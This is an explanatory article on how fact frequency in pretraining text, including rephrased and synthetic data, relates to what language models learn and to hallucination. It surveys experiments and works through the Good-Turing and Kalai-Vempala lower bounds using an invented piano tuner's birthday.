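# Fact frequency, knowledge acquisition and hallucination when pretraining text is rephrased or synthesized

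## What are fact frequency, hallucination and rephrased pretraining text?

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next word. It learns to do this from a very large body of training text. Fact frequency is the number of times the training text states a given fact. Frequency matters because models answer questions about common facts much better than questions about rare ones, and a model that has not learned a fact will often state a false one instead, which is called a hallucination. Developers now also train models on text that another model has rephrased or written. A fact that one person wrote down once may then appear dozens of times in training, so its frequency is no longer obvious.

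Training comes in stages. During pretraining, the model processes text in batches and adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token (a word or piece of a word) more probable. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six open models, this stage supplies most of a model's knowledge. The largest of the six was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Developers sometimes resume the same next-token training on text they choose, which is called continued pretraining. For example, *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining of an existing model, Kimi K2.5, on mostly code to build the coding model Composer 2.

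### One birthday, two counts

Language models are trained to predict text, not facts as such, and many different sentences can express the same fact. For example, these three passages share few words but all give the birth date of an invented piano tuner: "Thorvik was born on 14 March 1931", "Edda Thorvik (b. 14.3.1931)" and "Q: What is Edda Thorvik's date of birth? A: March 14th, 1931". A birth date is a good example because nobody can work it out from general knowledge, so a model has to guess if its training text didn't include the date.

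Suppose a local newspaper prints Thorvik's birthday in an obituary, and no other writer looks it up. Ten websites copy the obituary word for word. A developer then has a model reword the obituary ten times and adds the results to the training text. The fact's source count is the number of independent source documents that state it. Its exposure count is the number of times the training text states it, including copies, rewordings and repeated passes over the same text.

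| Training text | Source count | Exposure count |
|---|---|---|
| The obituary | 1 | 1 |
| The obituary and ten copies | 1 | 11 |
| The obituary, ten copies and ten rewordings | 1 | 21 |
| All of the above, read twice | 1 | 42 |
| The same, plus a local historian's page based on the parish register, read twice | 2 | 44 |

Only the historian raises the source count, because only the historian used a source other than the obituary. If the newspaper misprinted the day, all 21 statements in the third row are wrong, and a careful reader who knew they all came from the obituary would trust the twenty-first no more than the first. A model in pretraining usually lacks this information, so each statement makes it more likely to produce the same date, wherever the statement came from.

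A singleton fact is one with a source count of one. Thorvik's birthday is a singleton in every row except the last. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews work showing that web text roughly follows a power law, in which a small fraction of facts occur very often and most occur rarely.

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports a real experiment similar to the obituary example. The Kimi Team trained an early version of the model on wiki text in three ways: the original text ten times, one rewording ten times, or ten different rewordings once each. All three had the same sources and the same exposure count (about ten, provided the rewordings kept the facts). Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, was 23.76%, 27.39% and 28.94% respectively. So wording probably has some effect that the source and exposure counts don't capture. In the actual training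 run, the team reworded each large collection at most twice.

### Wrong answers, hallucinations and abstentions

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a model. Suppose someone asks a model when Edda Thorvik was born, and the correct answer is "14 March 1931". The answer "2 June 1934" would be a hallucination. "I don't know" would be an abstention, which earns no marks on most tests but isn't a hallucination because it asserts nothing false. "Wrong answer" is a broader term that also covers implausible replies, such as "45 March" or the name of a town.

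A test that reports only the share of correct answers cannot distinguish a model that invents a birthday for every stranger from one that always declines to answer, because both score close to zero. Badhe and colleagues find that on rare topics, models frequently produce fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty.

The definition also covers errors copied from the training text. If the newspaper misprinted the date, a model that learned the obituary perfectly will still give a plausible false answer. This counts as a hallucination even though better memorization would not prevent it.

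Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days given a 20% chance, and so on. Calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

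A model whose training text never included Thorvik's birthday is in much the same position. Even given the year, it could do no better than assign each day a probability of roughly 1 in 365. Across many such people, those probabilities would be about right. But a base model that has to continue the words "Edda Thorvik was born on" will normally produce a date, and that date will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Calibration therefore does not prevent hallucination, and there is a mathematical argument that it makes some hallucination unavoidable for singleton facts.

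Researchers use the word "calibration" in two ways. Some mean how closely the probabilities a model gives to statements match how often those statements occur in text. Others mean how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often the answers are correct, as in the rain and birthday examples.

### Kinds of rephrased and synthetic text

Rephrasing means using a model to rewrite existing documents in other words or formats for training. A synthesis pipeline is an automated procedure that turns source documents into many synthetic training texts. The instructions to the rewriting model vary a good deal between pipelines, but most of the synthetic text that restates facts is one of four kinds.

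A paraphrase changes the words of the original but keeps its content and viewpoint. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that NVIDIA built from the public web archive Common Crawl, includes low-quality web pages that a model rewrote in the style of Wikipedia. The rewriting was meant to remove noise and errors while keeping the useful information, and it reduced the pages from 403 billion tokens to 336 billion.

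Genre rewriting produces what is called an auxiliary view: the same knowledge explained in another genre or context. For a small German-first model, the developers behind *From Data to Device* (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B turn educationally weak web pages into passages from expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used tutorials, tables, lists of frequently asked questions and mathematical word problems. Changes like these can cost facts. A word problem about Thorvik's age might well keep the birthday, and a tutorial on tuning pianos would probably drop it. (The share of a document's facts that survive into its synthetic versions is its source-fact coverage.)

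Question-and-answer conversion turns statements into questions with answers. Su and colleagues asked for a mixture of yes/no, open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the factual content of a passage, then added the questions and answers to the end of the passage. A single training text can therefore state a birthday twice, once in the passage and once in an answer.

Some pipelines start from extracted facts or entities and write new text around them. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had a model extract informative factual statements from wiki articles, then gave each statement, with its original context, to a model that wrote a short-answer or multiple-choice question from it. Other pipelines list the people, places and concepts in a document and have a model write about how they relate. The output can differ greatly from the source in wording and structure, which makes it harder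 to trace a sentence to its source document.

### How much of it models read

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call model-written rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining text, whereas early language models learned mainly from text without them. They attribute the change to computing power for training growing much faster than the supply of good natural text. Their experiments suggest that the best share of rewrites for predicting general web text rises from under 10% in very small training runs to 32% in their largest.

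Nemotron-CC is the usual reference point for scale. Su and colleagues count 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens among its 6.3 trillion, while Niklaus and colleagues put its rephrased part at two trillion. FinePhrase, the open dataset that Niklaus and colleagues released, holds 486 billion tokens of web text rephrased by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

These totals don't show how unevenly a pipeline can treat individual documents. Su and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort web pages into five quality tiers. They applied five different prompts to the top tier and one prompt to the bottom tier, and left the middle tiers (about 78% of the tokens) unchanged for lack of time and computing resources. If the classifiers had placed Thorvik's obituary in the top tier, the birthday could appear seven times in the finished dataset: once in the original, once in each of four rewritten versions,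 and twice in the question-and-answer text. It would appear twice if the obituary were in the bottom tier, and once if it were in a middle tier. The source count is one in every case, so the exposure count of a singleton fact can depend on how a classifier rated the page containing it.

Several recent models were trained on this kind of text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA also applied the five prompts to the second-best tier, which yielded another 2.1 trillion tokens. Filtered web pages and synthetic text made from web pages together accounted for about 49% of Nemotron 3 Ultra's first 15 trillion training tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens of curated web text and synthetic text.

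Other developers also train models on NVIDIA's reworded text, because NVIDIA publishes its data. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026) came from NVIDIA's releases, including later versions of Nemotron-CC. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) trained its model for five passes on a set of NVIDIA's specialized synthetic texts, including Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content, so the model saw each fact five times as often as it appears in those texts.

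Not all synthetic text restates facts, so the total number of synthetic tokens can be a misleading guide to how often facts are repeated. The K2 Team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, but much of that text consists of worked mathematics and programming problems, which contain few facts such as birthdays. The dataset SYNTH, described in *It's All Training* (2026), is at the other extreme. Its makers cut 58,698 Wikipedia articles into segments totalling about 80 million tokens and generated 100 queries from every segment. With some auxiliary exercises added, the result was almost 80 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times the length of the source text. A fact in one of those segments may have a source count of one and an exposure count in the dozens, before any repeated passes over the data.

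### Which count did the frequency studies measure?

The findings that link frequency to knowledge come mostly from web-text models, which are pretrained mainly on human-written text collected from the web. In that text, a fact's source count and exposure count rise and fall together, so they are nearly interchangeable in practice. A president's birthday has many independent sources and a great many copies, while a piano tuner's has one source and usually few copies.

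The two counts were never strictly equal. Su and colleagues note that about 80% of DCLM and of FineWeb-Edu, two widely used web collections, consists of near-duplicates. They estimate that removing duplicates would shrink DCLM from 3.8 trillion tokens to 1.0 trillion, so the average passage appears nearly four times. Because of duplication, one run in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) trained on 482 billion tokens twice in place of a trillion different ones. Still, this duplication probably leaves the ranking of facts from common to rare roughly intact, so a study that needs only the ranking can use either count.

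Rephrasing separates the source count from the exposure count, so experiments that use it have had to control for the difference. *BeyondWeb* (2025) fixed what it calls source knowledge at 10 billion tokens of web text, then compared a model trained on this text twice with models trained on it once alongside a reworded version. The older frequency studies had little reason to include such a control, so it is unclear which count the accuracy they recorded followed. If it followed the source count, Thorvik's birthday is still a rare fact after ten rewordings, and a model will probably still get it wrong. If it followed the exposure count, the rewordings have made the birthday a fairly common fact.

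## How does what a model knows depend on how often web text states it?

The more training documents mention a fact, the more likely a model trained on web text is to answer questions about it correctly. Accuracy improves slowly, by roughly the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) documented this in two families of models with public training text, ranging from 125 million to 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

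### Counting the documents behind an answer

A fact can be worded in too many ways for anyone to search a web-sized dataset for all of them. Kandpal and colleagues instead estimated how often a fact appears by counting the training documents that mention both the main entity in a question and the main entity in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

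The resulting count is a rough measure of how often the training text states a fact, and a poor measure of how many independent sources state it. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A fact with 100 "relevant documents" might therefore have only about 33 that state it. The method also doesn't track where a document got its information, so ten websites with copies of Edda Thorvik's obituary would count as ten documents unless the dataset's builders had removed the copies.

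Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of them had no relation to accuracy, so a model doesn't learn an obscure fact about Dante merely because Dante is famous. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with better counts in *LMEnt*. They labelled entity mentions in Wikipedia, including many pronouns, and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the text. Joint mentions predicted accuracy better than mentions of either entity alone, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for frequency.

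### The shape of the curve

On questions from the trivia test TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, the largest model, rose from 25% to just over 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. That is about 10 points for each factor of ten, or roughly:

accuracy (%) = 15 + 10 × log₁₀(number of documents)

The table compares this curve with one on which accuracy is proportional to the number of documents and also reaches 55% at 10,000.

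| Relevant documents | Accuracy on the logarithmic curve | Accuracy if it were proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 0.055% |
| 100 | 35% | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 55% |

The two middle values on the logarithmic curve are calculated from the formula, not measured. Doubling the number of documents adds about 3 points, whether the fact starts with 10 documents or 5,000. One extra document adds about 0.4 points for a fact that has 10, and about 0.0004 points for a fact that has 10,000. So it is misleading to say that models learn facts "in proportion to" their frequency.

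*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the open model OLMo. Across several languages and at six points in training, the probability that the model recalled a fact correctly was roughly linear in the logarithm of the fact's frequency. This relationship was already visible early in training.

A logarithmic curve can't continue forever, because accuracy can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted an S-shaped curve in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the fitted formula was:

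quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is a quarter of the coefficient. A tenfold increase in S therefore adds at most about 0.12 to the quality score. This is fairly close to the 10 points per tenfold increase for BLOOM-176B, although the two studies measured different things. At the bottom of the curve, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different publication years.

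Counting errors may also make learning look slower than it is. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids these errors by inserting invented facts a known number of times into the training text of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper suggests that studies of natural text find slower learning because they count documents that mention an entity without stating the fact. This is plausible if the overcounting varies from fact to fact, as it probably does. Overcounting every fact by the same factor would only shift the accuracy curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, without flattening it.

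### Does frequency cause knowledge?

The curves above are correlations, and questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they looked at how well people answered the same kind of questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the pretraining data, so questions about rare facts weren't harder to understand.

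Second, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They sampled 100 questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all their relevant documents, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, because the first model was already bad at them. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training and was slightly worse overall.

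This is good evidence that the documents cause the knowledge. But the experiment only compared keeping all of a fact's documents with removing all of them, so it doesn't show whether adding documents causes knowledge to rise along the logarithmic curve. It also can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of the number of exposures, since removing every document takes both to zero.

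Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) use a more targeted method in *Rewriting History*. They return to a saved snapshot of a partly trained model, alter the documents that match certain facts, and repeat that stretch of training. Their results supported a link between documents mentioning a fact's two entities together and the model knowing that fact, but the documents found by existing methods didn't fully explain what the models could do. Some documents that teach a fact probably don't name both entities.

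### What a single exposure does

To see how frequency turns into knowledge, researchers insert invented facts into training text and choose the number of exposures themselves. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and resumed the pretraining of OLMo from saved snapshots with the passages mixed in. They divided the passages into three groups of 40:

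- The model read each passage in the first group ten times, word for word, at intervals of 100 training steps. (One step is one update of the model, on about 4 million tokens.)
- The model read each passage in the second group ten times at the same intervals, in a different wording each time.
- The model read each passage in the third group once.

Throughout, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of three kinds of test sentence: sentences copied from the passage, paraphrases of them, and sentences that required combining several statements.

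The probability jumped after each exposure and then decayed until the next one. Because the decay was incomplete after 100 steps, the gains accumulated. The first exposure had the largest effect, and each later one raised the log probability by roughly the same amount. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but a snapshot trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Longer pretraining seems to help because the model sees more facts more often, rather than because it learns more from each exposure.

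Forgetting followed a simple rule. If R is the share of the accumulated gain that remains, then between t₁ and t₂ steps after the last exposure it falls by about:

a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the constant a was mostly between 0.15 and 0.25. At a = 0.25, a quarter of the gain disappears between step 100 and step 1,000, and another quarter between step 1,000 and step 10,000.

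This line, if extended, would reach zero gain roughly 90 billion tokens after the last exposure for paraphrased test sentences and the middle snapshot of the larger model. If a fact comes up less often than that, the model loses everything it gained before it sees the fact again, so the gains never accumulate. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 170 times, evenly spaced, to recur within that interval. This is only an order-of-magnitude illustration. The researchers observed forgetting over about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated the rest, and they warn that the true threshold probably differs between kinds of facts.

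### Duplicates against paraphrases

Chang and colleagues also found that repeating passages word for word produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing them on all three kinds of test sentence, including the paraphrased ones. But the model forgot repeated passages faster, and by step 2,000 the two groups had reached similar levels. Paraphrasing had a clearer effect on the gap between copied and paraphrased test sentences, which it nearly closed. This suggests that the model was learning the fact more than the wording.

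The researchers use the difference in forgetting to explain why removing duplicates from training text improves models. However, the difference is small and doesn't always appear. These are the values of a for paraphrased test sentences:

| Model and snapshot | Repeated word for word | Reworded each time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, early | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 7 billion parameters, middle | 0.25 | 0.23 |
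| 7 billion parameters, late | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 billion parameters, middle | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion parameters, late | 0.20 | 0.19 |

At its middle snapshot, the smaller model forgot the reworded passages faster. The two groups also contained different invented facts, so the passages themselves could explain some of the variation. The study measured only probabilities, not whether the model would produce the right answer. It shows fairly convincingly that the effects of exposures accumulate and fade, but it is weak evidence that rewording slows forgetting.

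### Facts below a threshold

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report a second way that a fact can be too rare for a model to learn. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text, and varied the biographies' share of the mixture and the size of the model. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer.

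Recall rose abruptly once biographies made up a large enough share of the training text. A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies scored near zero at a share of 30% and about 80% at a share of 40%. Longer training barely helped at a share of 20%, where accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 200 times in one case and 3,000 times in another. So repeating a fact many times doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it if the fact makes up too little of the training text.

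Their explanation is that a model has limited storage and that training fills it with whatever reduces prediction errors most. Storing one more bit about a fact reduces the average error in proportion to the fact's frequency in the text, f. The alternative is to use that bit for the general patterns of web text. Error on web text falls with model size M roughly as M^(−α), so the benefit of one more bit falls as M^(−(α+1)). The fact is worth storing only if f exceeds that benefit, which gives a threshold:

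f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The argument assumes that training makes the best use of the storage, which real training may not do. Still, the prediction was quite close. Gu and colleagues estimated the exponent, α + 1, at 1.283 from the web-text errors and at 1.152 from the thresholds they measured. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency, though this evidence is correlational.

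If the explanation is right, a small model should learn more from fewer facts. The researchers tested this by discarding some of the 1.28 million biographies and repeating the rest more often to fill the gap. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the biographies when trained on all of them, but reached about 40% accuracy when trained on 56% of them. At 62.5%, each person again appeared too rarely, and accuracy was near zero. In another test, the researchers added very short restatements of facts from Wikipedia biographies while keeping the total share of biographical text at 10%, which raised the number of birth dates learned by up to 20 times.

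The short restatements added no new sources, yet the model still learned far more, which suggests that knowledge depends on how often a model sees a fact rather than on how many sources state it. The invented facts in these experiments also each have a single origin, so the model can only have learned them through repeated exposure.

The smooth curve for BLOOM-176B is an average over thousands of questions, so it could be consistent with a sharp threshold for each fact. Facts differ in how hard they are to learn and in how clearly documents state them, so their thresholds may differ too. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 10 and 100 documents as between 100 and 1,000, the share of facts above their thresholds rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in documents, even if accuracy on each fact jumps suddenly at its threshold. This is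 only a possible explanation, because nobody has measured the spread directly.

The two accounts of rarity differ on the effect of batch size, the amount of text a model processes per step. Chang and colleagues estimated that a batch 16 times smaller would shorten the learnability threshold about thirtyfold, so facts would have to appear much more often to be learned. Gu and colleagues varied batch size by a factor of four and found little difference, with slightly better learning from smaller batches. The two studies used different models and ranges of batch size, and it isn't clear which result applies to large training runs.

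### Plateaus, and hallucinations that arrive with knowledge

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked at the order in which learning happens. For *How do language models learn facts?*, they trained small models, mostly with about 44 million parameters, entirely on invented biographies, and tested them with wordings that they had held back for each person. Learning went through three phases:

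1. The model quickly learned which answers are common overall, such as the range of possible birthplaces.
2. Accuracy then stopped improving. The model did as well as possible for a model that knew nothing about any individual.
3. Finally, the model began to connect particular people with their own details.

The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to the place where it predicts the answer. These connections depend on attention, which determines which earlier words influence a prediction. To check that they were the bottleneck, the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, and the plateau disappeared.

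The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could develop the connections from the common people and then use them for everyone. But the rare people then took longer to learn. Training on a small group first and then on the whole population gave the best results. These results suggest that frequent repetition of presidents' birthdays helps a model learn the mechanism it needs to recall a piano tuner's birthday.

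The researchers also tested the models on people who were absent from the training text. During the plateau, the models' predictions for these unseen people matched the overall spread of answers and were calibrated, meaning that the models' confidence matched how often they were right. As soon as the models began to learn about the people in the training text, they also began to hallucinate, giving confident wrong answers about unseen people. They were still less confident about unseen people than about those in the training text, so their confidence retained some information about what they knew.

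When the models were then trained on new people, they quickly lost knowledge about the old ones, well before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced how much knowledge the models had lost by the end but didn't prevent the initial drop. These results are causal because the researchers controlled the data, but the models were small and the biographies followed templates. It is unclear how distinct the three phases would be in a large model trained on ordinary text.

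### What newer models know about rare facts

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Later models have done much better than this suggests, at least on facts from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the article text that preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, including two that asked for it in reverse.

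GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall 25–33% of them. Encoding differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, while recall often differed by more than 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, with some of the largest gains on obscure facts. In these models, rarity seems to affect mainly whether the model can recall a fact when the question is unfamiliar, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model hasn't encoded the fact.

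The frequency effect is also clear outside Wikipedia. Smith and colleagues found that quality rose with the number of works on a topic in 37 of their 38 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Larger models do recall rarer facts. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

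Both studies of newer models are correlational, because the developers don't publish the training text and the researchers had to estimate frequency from page views or publication counts. The 95–98% figure probably overstates how much these models have stored about people like Edda Thorvik. Developers favour Wikipedia as training text and other websites copy it widely, so even an obscure Wikipedia fact may have appeared far more often during training than a birthday in a single local obituary.

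## Why do facts seen only once lead to hallucination?

Birthdays that appear only once in the training text matter mainly as a sign that others are missing. If many of the birthdays in a large sample of text appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all. A base model can't learn the missing birthdays, so it guesses and is almost always wrong. Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and colleagues used this reasoning to derive a mathematical lower limit on how often a base model hallucinates.

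### Estimating what a sample leaves out

The missing mass is the probability that the next statement drawn from a source is a fact absent from the sample. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it from the sample alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample.

Suppose a sample contains ten birthday statements. Five give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, one gives Thorvik's and one gives a local baker's. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the estimated chance that the next statement is about someone new is 20%. (Half of the four people are singletons, but the estimate divides by the number of statements, not the number of people.)

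This works because the next statement from the source is a random draw, just like each of the ten we already have. If we remove one of the ten at random, there is a 20% chance that it is a singleton, meaning that the other nine don't mention the person it concerns. The chance that the next statement concerns someone new should therefore also be about 20%.

The algebra gives the same answer. If a fact makes up a share q of the source, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Adding up over all facts:

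expected missing mass = Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ

expected singleton rate = Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

These two sums differ by at most 1/n. The singleton rate and the missing mass also vary by chance from sample to sample, but not by much if the sample is large. With 99% probability, they are within 0.19 of each other for 1,000 statements and within 0.0006 for 100 million. These bounds hold for any source, provided the draws are independent.

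### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to set a floor under hallucination. They made the setting as favourable to the model as they could:

- The training documents are independent draws from a source that never changes.
- Each document states at most one fact, and every stated fact is true.
- The facts are arbitrary, which means that nobody can work them out from rules or from other facts. Birthdays are arbitrary, whereas "572 is less than 120,523" is not.
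- There are far more plausible false statements than true ones.
- Once training is over, every statement absent from the training text is equally likely to be true.

In this setting a fact's source count and exposure count are the same, because every document is an independent draw.

Here, a model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives statements match how often such statements occur in text. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of one in a million, those statements together make up about 0.1% of what the source produces. Kalai and Vempala apply this test to facts rather than tokens, so every wording of Thorvik's birthday counts towards the same fact. Calibration on tokens is not very informative, because old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated on tokens yet mostly produce gibberish.

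With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

MF is the singleton rate and n is the number of training documents. Mis is the miscalibration, a number between 0 and 1. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the average true probability within each group of statements to which the model gives similar probabilities.

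The reasoning behind the bound has three steps:

1. The singleton rate is close to the missing mass. If it is 20%, the source produces facts absent from the training text about 20% of the time.
2. A calibrated model must also produce statements absent from the training text at least about 20% of the time. If it gave them all a probability of zero, it would be badly miscalibrated, because the source produces some of them quite often.
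3. Nearly all of the absent statements are false, and the model has no way to pick out the true ones. So nearly all of the new statements it produces are false.

Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with posts about who ate what, where and when. If half of such posts state a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the similar posts it writes. This minimum rate of hallucination depends on the kind of fact. It is low for references to books and articles, because CVs, web pages and indexes repeat them, so few appear only once. Models still invent references, as Smith and colleagues found, so hallucination must have other sources too. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one.

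The lower bound on the hallucination rate can't be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that memorizes every fact in its training text. It produces a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and a random memorized fact otherwise. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

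The 2024 bound covers only text that a model writes without a prompt, and it is nearly useless for birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the term with the factor of 300 comes to 300/364, or 0.82. The bound is therefore informative only if more than 82% of the statements are singletons. It works better for lunches, which have far more false possibilities.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, fixed both problems. In their model of arbitrary facts, each training example is a question with a response. The response is either the correct answer or "I don't know". Nature has picked each correct answer at random from a list of possible answers, so no answer gives any clue about another. Their Theorem 2 covers any training method, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

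err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
| err | The probability that the model gives a wrong answer, when questions come up as often as they do in the source | The quantity to bound |
| N | The number of training examples | 100 million |
| sr | The singleton rate: the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once (ignoring "I don't know"), divided by N | 0.20 |
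| E_c | The set of wrong answers to question c | 364 dates for each person |
| δ | The calibration gap, explained below | Unknown |

The vertical bars around E_c mean the size of the set, "min" means the smallest size for any question, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the term for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.0055. The term for sample size is (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000, or 0.0146. The result is:

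err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

If δ is close to zero, the model gives a wrong date to at least 18% of birthday questions.

The bound needs a large sample. These are the results for the same singleton rate at other sample sizes:

| N | Term for sample size | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | None |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ |
| 100 million | 0.0146 | 0.180 − δ |
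| 10 billion | 0.0017 | 0.193 − δ |

At N = 1,000, the right-hand side is below zero even if every statement is a singleton, so the bound gives no information. This is because the proof uses generous safety margins, which are larger than the effect in a small sample. Small models trained on small samples may still hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit. Some perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at most:

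sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

In the birthday example this is 0.201. The best possible calibrated model therefore gives a wrong date to between 18% and 20% of questions.

The model that achieves this limit memorizes every answer in the training text, including those that appear only once. It hallucinates only when it guesses about people like Thorvik's neighbours, whose birthdays no document in the sample mentions. Chang and colleagues found that the effect of one exposure fades as training continues, so a real base model will probably also be wrong about many singletons, and its hallucination rate could be well above the floor.

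### Why the bound holds

The proof turns the model into a judge of true and false statements. Imagine a quiz in which half of the items are correct responses from the source and the other half are questions with a random wrong answer. The model marks an item as true if it gives that response a probability above 1/364, and as false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that:

err ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items marked incorrectly) − 2/364 − δ

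The model can mark an item incorrectly in two ways, and each implies hallucinations:

- It marks a wrong date as true. In that case it gives the date a probability above 1/364, while the date's weight in the quiz is only half of 1/364. The model therefore produces such dates at least twice as often as they appear in the quiz.
- It marks a correct date as false. In that case the source produces responses that the model considers unlikely. If δ is small, the model also produces unlikely responses about as often as the source does. Few of them can be right, because each question has only two valid responses (the date and "I don't know"), and each has a probability of at most 1/364.

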